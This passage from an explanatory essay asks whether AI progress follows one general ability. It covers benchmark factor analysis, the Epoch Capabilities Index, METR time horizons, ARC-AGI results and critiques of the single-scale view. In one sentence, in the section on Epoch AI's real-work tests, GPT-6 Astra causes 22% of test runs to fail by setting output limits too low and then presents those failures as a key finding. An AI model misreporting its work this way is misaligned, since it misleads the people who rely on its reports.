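Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers gather every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He sees no reason to expect this contest preparation to carry over to other work.

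He also thinks developers choose practice tasks that help with published tests, usually without meaning to, because they want a new model to score well at its release. If models also generalise poorly, this would explain why they could pass hard tests in 2025 and still fail at simple work. His example was a model that fixed one bug but introduced a second, then fixed the second but brought back the first.

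None of the transfer experiments compares a model with people who had the same practice. The part of Sutskever's claim about people rests on the analogy and on how little data people need. But a model that needs more data may still apply what it learns widely, so a gap in sample efficiency doesn't necessarily mean a gap in transfer. The experiments do support a weaker form of his claim, since models improved much more at the tasks they had practised than at distant ones.

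The money that developers spend on separate practice environments, which Patel had raised with Amodei as an objection, is consistent with either view. If Amodei is right, a model that has practised with a dozen office programs should learn the thirteenth with much less help, and the cost of training it on each further program should fall. If Sutskever is right, that cost should stay about the same. The leading developers have not published figures that would show which is happening.

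*SEAgent* (2025) tested this on a small scale with an agent that learns to operate computer programs. A single agent trained on all the programs at once did worse than specialists that had each trained on one. The developers then trained a single agent to imitate the specialists' successful attempts and gave it more reinforcement learning across the programs. This agent did better than the specialists. Combining the skills in one model could therefore improve performance, but the developers first had to train a separate agent on each program.

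### Mathematics as the test case

General-purpose models have advanced furthest in mathematics, and OpenAI has stressed that it didn't build special systems for the subject. Its model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working entirely in text without mathematical software, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The company said it had not trained the model specifically on Olympiad tasks. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that three researchers spent two months on the final stage of the work, building on the company's existing systems and favouring methods that would also work outside mathematics.

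In 2026, AI models solved research problems as well as contest problems. In May an OpenAI model settled an 80-year-old question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that it was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of Astra in fields as different as high-dimensional geometry, quantum complexity and cryptography. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens.

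In October, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts written by another unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. Most results took an average of about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so OpenAI did not need a long, expensive search for each one.

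These results are very good evidence of generalisation within mathematics, because they cover many branches of the subject and the problems were unsolved, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They are also strong evidence that one model can do research-level work in many branches, which few mathematicians can do.

They are much weaker evidence of transfer from outside mathematics. A "general-purpose" model is one that its developer did not build for a single field, but its training can still include an enormous amount of mathematics. To find out how much the mathematics contributed, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without it, and it has published no such comparison. Yin and colleagues' results with small models suggest that training on mathematics matters more for harder problems. Training on conversation helped almost as much as training on mathematics for the ordinary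 problems, but on the harder AIME problems it raised scores by 4.0 points, compared with 6.6 for training on mathematics.

Other fields, such as chess and protein design, have also advanced, but *AI and the future of math* (2026), the June episode of Dwarkesh Podcast with Grant Sanderson, describes progress in mathematics as much faster, and as uneven even within mathematics. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that this unevenness could last a long time. If the mathematics results came mainly from a general reasoning ability, other fields that depend on reasoning should have kept up better. They might still lag for other reasons, such as slow experiments or a lack of good tests, so the gap is evidence against that explanation but does not refute it.

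Because of this progress, Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, as he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still argued that models lack basic learning capabilities, which makes them less useful at work. He combines the two views by predicting that AI will become as good as the best people at AI research, and that automated research will then speed up progress everywhere else. His forecast therefore requires the methods that worked in mathematics to work for AI research too, but it doesn't require practice at mathematics to make a model a good lawyer or biologist.

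## Whether one number can measure AI progress

Researchers can also look for a general ability without training new models, by giving many existing models the same tests and checking whether those that do well on one test do well on the others. Psychologists have long done this with people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones, and proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explained this. A general factor is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

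### How researchers extract a general factor

Researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale the columns so that every test has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), which gives five tests a total variance of 5. They then use a common method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is called the first component, and its variance is called the eigenvalue.

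Suppose every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8. All five tests then get the same weight, 1/√5, and the variance of the sum is a fifth of the total of all the entries in the correlation table. That table has five 1s, because each test correlates perfectly with itself, and 20 entries of 0.8:

eigenvalue = (5 + 20 × 0.8) / 5 = 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2

The first component therefore accounts for 4.2 / 5 = 84% of the variance, and the other four account for 4% each. If the five tests were unrelated, each component would account for 20%.

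### The same factor without a general ability

Test scores can correlate at 0.8 even when no general ability causes the correlation. Suppose two unrelated skills both improve with a model's release date. In each score, the date contributes a variance of 4 and everything else contributes 1. The two scores therefore share 4 of their total variance of 5, so they correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. Five such skills would produce the same 84% factor, even if practice at one never helped with another. The scores would rise together because developers put more computation, data and effort into all five skills every year. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and larger vocabularies.

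Godfrey Thomson offered another explanation in 1916, that different tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. If each test depends equally on 100 independent skills and any two tests share 80 of them, the tests again correlate at 0.8.

Researchers can partly check for these explanations by subtracting the trend over time from each test's scores. In the release-date example, the correlation would then disappear. The correlation would remain if it came from Thomson's overlap or from a real general ability, so researchers cannot use this check to distinguish between those two.

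### Studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension explained the most shared variance (33%) and correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. These findings may still be compatible with a general factor, because statisticians can often describe the same scores either as several correlated factors or as one general factor plus some smaller ones. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights, so it may largely reflect model size.

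Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. Their general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They thought this factor resembled achievement more than intelligence, because the tests mostly measured acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of how well the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

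*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) studied about 100 public models. One component explained nearly 80% of the variance in their benchmark scores, and three explained about 97%. Within a family of models trained the same way at different sizes, scores on these components rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much computation they needed to reach a given level. The general factor therefore partly measures how much computation a developer used and how efficiently, as the release-date example would suggest.

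*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks. It treats this as a limitation of the benchmarks, since many of them appear to measure the same thing. One factor might explain less of the variance if the tests included steering a robot arm or remembering last week's conversation.

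Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested the effect of release date directly. Among 19 models with scores on all five chosen tests, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted a linear time trend from each test, the average correlation was 0.71 and the first component still accounted for 77%, which matches the formula above: (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 = 0.77. Release date therefore explains some of the factor but not most of it. Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size and budget, so subtracting the trend does not remove the effect of computation.

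| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, at least partly correlated |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66% of the variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | About 100 | Standard benchmarks | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
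| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component 90%, or 77% without the date trend |

In people, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores. The higher figures for language models don't show that their abilities are more unified, because the samples mix weak early models with much stronger later ones. Testing toddlers and professors together would also produce a very strong factor.

Krakauer argues that the factor has begun to weaken. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. A narrower range of models could also produce much of the drop. If the variance from release date in the earlier example fell from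 4 to 1, the correlation between tests would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and the first component's share of the variance across four tests would fall from 85% to 62.5%, even though the skills were as unrelated as before.

Krakauer's evidence of specialisation also needs care, because subtracting the general factor can itself create the appearance of a trade-off between skills. For five equally correlated tests, the subtraction alone produces an average correlation of −0.25 between the remaining scores, close to the −0.24 found for the five tests here. The individual pairs are more informative. After the subtraction, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at +0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80. This hints at a difference between solving hard problems and carrying out routine procedures, although 19 models are a small sample for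 such a conclusion.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark lasts long enough to measure years of progress, because leading models eventually get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one index. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)</sup>)

where *C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's capability, which is its score on the index, and *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α<sub>*b*</sub> sets how quickly the expected score changes around that point.

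The formula lets Epoch AI compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. An old model that scores 27% on it has a capability of 130, and a newer one that scores 73% has a capability of 150. If the newer model scores only 27% on a harder benchmark with the same slope, that benchmark's difficulty is 160. A third model that scores 73% on the harder benchmark then has a capability of 170, even though it was never tested on the first one. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and publishes a range of plausible values for each model.

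The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. How much an extra point raises a model's score depends on the benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model must gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and only about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the highest score, 169. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166. The best score rose by roughly a point and a half a month both in the 14 or so months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and in the 13 or so months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

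These scores are less exact than they look. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives earlier scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Both later rose by two or three points, probably because Epoch AI added new results and recalculated the index. Three points is about two months of progress at the recent pace.

The formula also gives each model a single capability score, so it produces one ranking even if the models are good at different things. Epoch AI's separate indexes for some fields show differences that the general index does not. At the time of Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index and had a record mathematics score of 170, but it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software engineering index. If the software benchmarks resemble its work, a company that chose a coding model by the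 general index alone would have picked the weaker model for that work.

Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. The chess program Stockfish, an extreme case, could not answer any questions on most of the benchmarks.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model should succeed half the time. It is not how long the model can work on its own, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

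With *t* for the human time and *h* for the horizon, METR's curve for a model has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)</sup>)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same kind of curve as Epoch AI's, but METR measures the difficulty of a task by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. If β were 0.6, it would succeed at about 77% of tasks a quarter as long (34 minutes) and 23% of tasks four times as long (about nine hours). Requiring 80% reliability would shorten its horizon to about 28 minutes, although METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

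*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took eight hours or longer, and it had timed people on only five of those. By May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The time horizon is therefore least precise for the most capable models, which are the ones people most want to compare.

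The horizon also varies greatly between fields, although METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work. In its 2025 comparison, horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model that could do an eight-hour programming task might therefore fail at an office task that takes a person five minutes.

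Tasks of the same length can also differ widely in difficulty for a model, even within software. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If difficulty depended only on how long a task takes a person, GPT-5 would have succeeded about half the time at nearly all of them.

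METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, because they come with full instructions and a computer can check the results. Its human testers were new to each project, so they probably took longer than someone who worked on it every day. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a new contractor's day of work on a well-specified assignment than to an experienced employee's day of work.

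### Measuring the uneven profile

Another approach is to score abilities separately before adding them up. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of ten points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
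|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled, but it doesn't show that three of the ten scores stayed the same. If one general ability had been growing, all ten should have risen to some extent. The lack of change in long-term memory may be unsurprising, because a released model's weights stay fixed and developers can store memories for it outside the network.

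Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to add the scores, which lets strength in mathematics make up for a lack of memory. If they had multiplied the ten scores and taken the tenth root, GPT-5 would have scored 0, because one of its scores is 0. An employer may need something between these two methods, since some jobs need very little memory of earlier work and others are impossible without it.

In 2026, AI agents' success rates varied widely even within one occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that they failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model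 for its users.

If the two kinds of task were equally long and β were 0.6, METR's formula would give the same agents a horizon about 16 times longer for monitoring than for inference code. At one doubling every seven months, that is more than two years of progress. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over and may have been more selective with some kinds than with others.

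Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research, and graded the results by hand (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had about as much background as a new employee and one attempt at each task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about those models.

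The results for the newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) give the clearest comparison with the index. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest index scores, which were nearly equal, but on Epoch AI's tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 percentage points more. Neither reached the standard for an employee on any task. October's version of the test had only 11 tasks, so one or two unusual results could shift these averages noticeably. Still, an organisation with work like Epoch AI's would have had good reason to prefer Fable 5.2, and could not have learned this from the index.

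### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that researchers measure how broadly and reliably a model performs instead of trying to measure its intelligence. They note that models that do well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often treated as a test of intelligence, are not always the ones people prefer in LMArena, where users compare answers. They argue that researchers can assess a model's breadth without assuming that a hidden quality called intelligence causes its success, or that a fixed set of tasks will always represent that quality.

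They define generality first as average performance over a chosen range of tasks. An average can hide a great deal, however, so they also consider how success changes with difficulty. Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that a model completes (this *h* is not METR's horizon). The spread *S* and generality Γ are

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h* and Γ = 1 / *S*

where *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks the model completes. A model that does every easy task and then fails at every hard one has a small spread. A model with scattered successes has a larger one.

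| Model | Tasks it completes | Spread *S* | Generality Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | All up to difficulty 1, none beyond | 0.29 | 3.46 |
| Patchy | Half at every difficulty up to 2 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| Strong | All up to difficulty 2, none beyond | 0.82 | 1.22 |

If tasks are spread evenly over the range of difficulty, the steady and patchy models complete the same number. A user can rely on the steady model for anything below a known level, so Γ rightly gives it a higher score than the patchy one. But the strong model gets the lowest score, even though it can do everything the other two can. Γ is therefore useful for comparing models with similar average performance, but not for measuring progress.

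The proposal also doesn't specify which tasks to include or how much weight to give each one. These choices affect an average of performance as much as they affect the Epoch index, but they are easier to make for a particular purpose. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* treats AGI as a product that covers enough tasks to replace hired labour. On that definition, the natural weights are what people currently pay for each task.

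### What an index can and cannot predict

A single index works well for measuring large differences between models. By Epoch AI's formula, if one model is expected to score 50% on a benchmark, a model 20 points higher on the index is expected to score 83% if the benchmark has WeirdML's slope and 99% if it has ARC-AGI's. GPT-5 has such a lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ruan and colleagues also used GPT-4's results on simpler tests to predict how well it would perform as an agent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the Epoch index, proposes using such scores to detect a sudden acceleration in progress. An index suits this purpose because it averages out the peculiarities of individual tests.

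A general score is much less useful for choosing between models with similar scores. Suppose a general factor explains 84% of the variance on a test, as in the first example, and scores on the test have a standard deviation of 20 points. The unexplained 16% has a standard deviation of 8 points (20 × √0.16). The difference on this test between two models with the same general score would then have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, a gap of 17 points or more would occur in about one comparison in eight. The gap on Epoch AI's tasks is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, but it also shows that such a factor may be of little help in comparing two leading models.

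Predictions are even weaker for work unlike the benchmarks used to build the index. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can grade, which are also the tasks developers have the most opportunity to train on. The general factor may not extend to other tasks, and correlations among the existing tests cannot show whether it does.

An index also does not show when a model becomes good enough to do a job unaided. Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% on their tasks means a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. Epoch AI had already dropped the simple task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The tasks people hand over can therefore change suddenly even when the index rises steadily, and an employer has to test each task to find out when that happens.

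## Arguments against a single line toward AGI, and the replies

An index can rise for years and still be a poor measure of progress toward AGI if the abilities it tracks do not lead there. Critics of the single-line view give five main reasons why those abilities may not lead to AGI. Some critics deny that abilities lie on a single scale. Others accept a scale, usually of learning ability, but argue that current methods have stalled on it or lack something needed to advance further.

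| Argument | Does it allow a single scale? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Early successes may not lie on the road to AGI | Yes, but the scale may end before AGI | Whether a specific obstacle holds |
| Skill is not intelligence | Yes, efficiency at learning new skills | Tests on unfamiliar tasks |
| No ability is truly general | Some versions do and some don't | Mostly the definition of "general" |
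| General capability may come as many services | It doesn't need one | What developers build and customers buy |
| Current systems lack essential parts | Yes, but a better learner is not enough | Whether engineers can add the parts |

### The first-step fallacy

In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work full time on machine translation, argued that computers would never translate well without human help. One of his examples was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy who finds his toy box. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A program with only a dictionary and a grammar cannot determine this. Bar-Hillel thought his colleagues, having produced rough translations, were wrong to assume that more work of the same kind would produce good ones.

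The first-step fallacy is the mistake of treating a method's early success as proof that it will go on to solve the whole problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the idea and compared AI researchers to someone who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by continuing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell put a version of it first among the four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). A method can solve the easy part of a problem and be useless for the rest, and its early success looks the same as that of a method that can solve the whole problem. Early success alone therefore does not show how much work remains or whether the method can do it.

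Two readers made the same point with analogies in the 2021 exchange on Astral Codex Ten. Dionysus imagined a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who has seen gunpowder weapons improve for two centuries and warns that they will one day destroy whole cities. The engineer is right about the danger, but a "Gunpowder Safety Committee" could do nothing useful because nobody has discovered uranium or knows what an isotope is. The other reader described a Stone Age builder who piles up rocks and then has a vision of the Burj Dubai. A pile of rocks will never become a slender skyscraper. The builder's descendants need steel, and the chemistry of iron ore seems to have nothing to do with tall buildings.

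Alexander answered that such analogies assume what they are meant to prove, because whether they support worrying about AI depends on which cases people choose for comparison. He reused the Constantinople story to support both conclusions. If present harms are like fireworks that keep people awake and future AI is like the Ottomans' cannons, the city should prepare for the cannons. If present harms are like the cannons and future AI is like nuclear weapons, the city should not look so far ahead.

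This is a fair answer to the analogies, but it does not show that progress leads in a single line to AGI. Alexander's argument for that still relied on the similarity of rat and human brains and on the success of the learning blob. The analogies also differ from AI in two ways. Engineers can explain that stacked rock makes a poor skyscraper because it cracks easily when it bends, but nobody has a comparable theory of what neural networks can't learn. And AI agents already do some of the work of AI research, whereas gunpowder could not help anyone discover fission.

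Bar-Hillel's example gives some support to each side. Language models now have no trouble with the box and the pen, so he was wrong that the obstacle was permanent. But they overcame it by learning from enormous amounts of text, whereas someone extrapolating from the translation programs of 1960 would have correctly predicted success but expected it to come from refining those programs' dictionaries and grammars.

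The logical point still holds in 2026, but it is much weaker against people who extrapolate from a long series of steps, which now includes original mathematics, than it was against those who extrapolated from the first step. Critics now have to name the next obstacle, and researchers can then test that claim.

### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet, a software engineer who later co-founded the ARC Prize foundation, did name an obstacle and built tests for it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it. They can program the solution in, or give the system unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, his measure is the average over many tasks of

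skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + practice).

Suppose a person and a model reach the same skill at a new game, and intelligence is measured by dividing that skill, set at 1, by the sum of prior relevant knowledge and practice. The person starts with one unit of knowledge and needs one unit of practice, which gives 1/2. The model starts with 100 units of knowledge and needs half a unit of practice, which gives 1/100.5, or about 0.01. The model needed half as much practice, but by this measure it is about 50 times less intelligent. Accumulating skills is therefore progress toward general intelligence only if those skills reduce the practice needed to learn the next one by more than they add to prior knowledge.

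Chollet accepts that there is a scale, but for years he thought that language models had made little progress on it. In 2024, he said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years, because the whole industry had turned to language models (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). In the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization".

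The tasks in his ARC-AGI tests need little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, counting and shape. In the first two versions, a system is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Scores on both versions stayed low for a while and then rose quickly. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, reached about 88% for roughly $4,500 a task. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 96% for about $7 a task, and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for under $14 a task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest, where systems must run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

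ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is closer to Chollet's definition because it measures practice directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal actions. The score compares how many actions a system needs on each level with how many people need on their first attempt. A system gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than people needed.

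The people were about 500 members of the public, whom the organisers did not select for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* sets the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. It reports each model's scores on two tests. In the standard test, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other, software from the model's developer also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

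| Model | Standard test | With the developer's memory software |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% ($26,098) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The early failures looked like a lack of understanding. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that scored under 0.5%. The models often correctly identified what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the whole game worked, and they sometimes dropped a correct idea or kept a wrong one.

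A few months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that programs would need far more exploration than people, and so would remain less efficient even after they could finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

This is strong evidence against the claim that current methods have stalled. Chollet had said when the test came out that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his forecast for AGI forward, as Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports. His narrower claim about pre-training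 may still be right, since scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose sharply only when developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

However, an action count leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because it measures practice within a game but not what the model learned beforehand. For a leading model, that includes trillions of words and probably many puzzle games. Chollet wrote in February that scores would rise quickly if the big laboratories trained for the test, and he expected that to take about a year. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would need few actions in a new one, and its score would be weaker evidence of how it copes with unfamiliar kinds of task. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this practice the models have had.

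Prior knowledge is also the hardest term to measure. Chollet defined it using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which no procedure can calculate in general. A critic can therefore always attribute a model's quick learning to hidden knowledge. To make the objection testable, the critic has to predict something, such as that the same models will do badly on games unlike anything in their training.

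Efficiency can also be measured by cost. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for about 1,470 attempts before bonuses. But the cost of a given score on ARC-AGI-1 fell several hundredfold in about a year, so this gap may not last.

Specialised engineering can also raise scores without much general ability. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, higher than the contest's winning score the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open language model, that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary design and training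 choices rather than any single component. It is impossible to tell from the score alone how much of it came from the model.

A forum post from November 2025, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, makes a stronger version of Chollet's argument. It calculates that AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of play to reach a level at StarCraft that people reach in 23 years at most, a ratio of over 2,500. It argues that developers cannot make up for this inefficiency with scale, because another increase in reinforcement learning as large as the last would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. It also claims that language models had not produced a single correct and new idea in any academic field.

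The last point was refuted in 2026, when OpenAI's models solved research problems in many branches of mathematics. The electricity calculation assumes that developers can improve models only by scaling up what they did before, but they have kept finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The post's argument is stronger for skills for which little data exists. Its example is psychotherapy, where nearly all sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, so even professors struggle to find recordings to show their students. A model that needs far more examples than a student does would struggle to learn such a skill, unless it could learn most of it from related material.

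The distinction between skill and intelligence holds, but the conclusion that accumulating skills brings no progress looks wrong, because models that had learned a great deal became much faster at learning unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3's games are still small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra to be AGI. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will measure the ability to come up with new ideas.

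### Whether human intelligence is general

Chollet thinks current methods may be slow to reach general intelligence, while Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, doubts that general intelligence exists. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. In Kelly's account, evolution produced many kinds of minds, each suited to its own way of life, rather than a ranking with people at the top, and AI will add more kinds.

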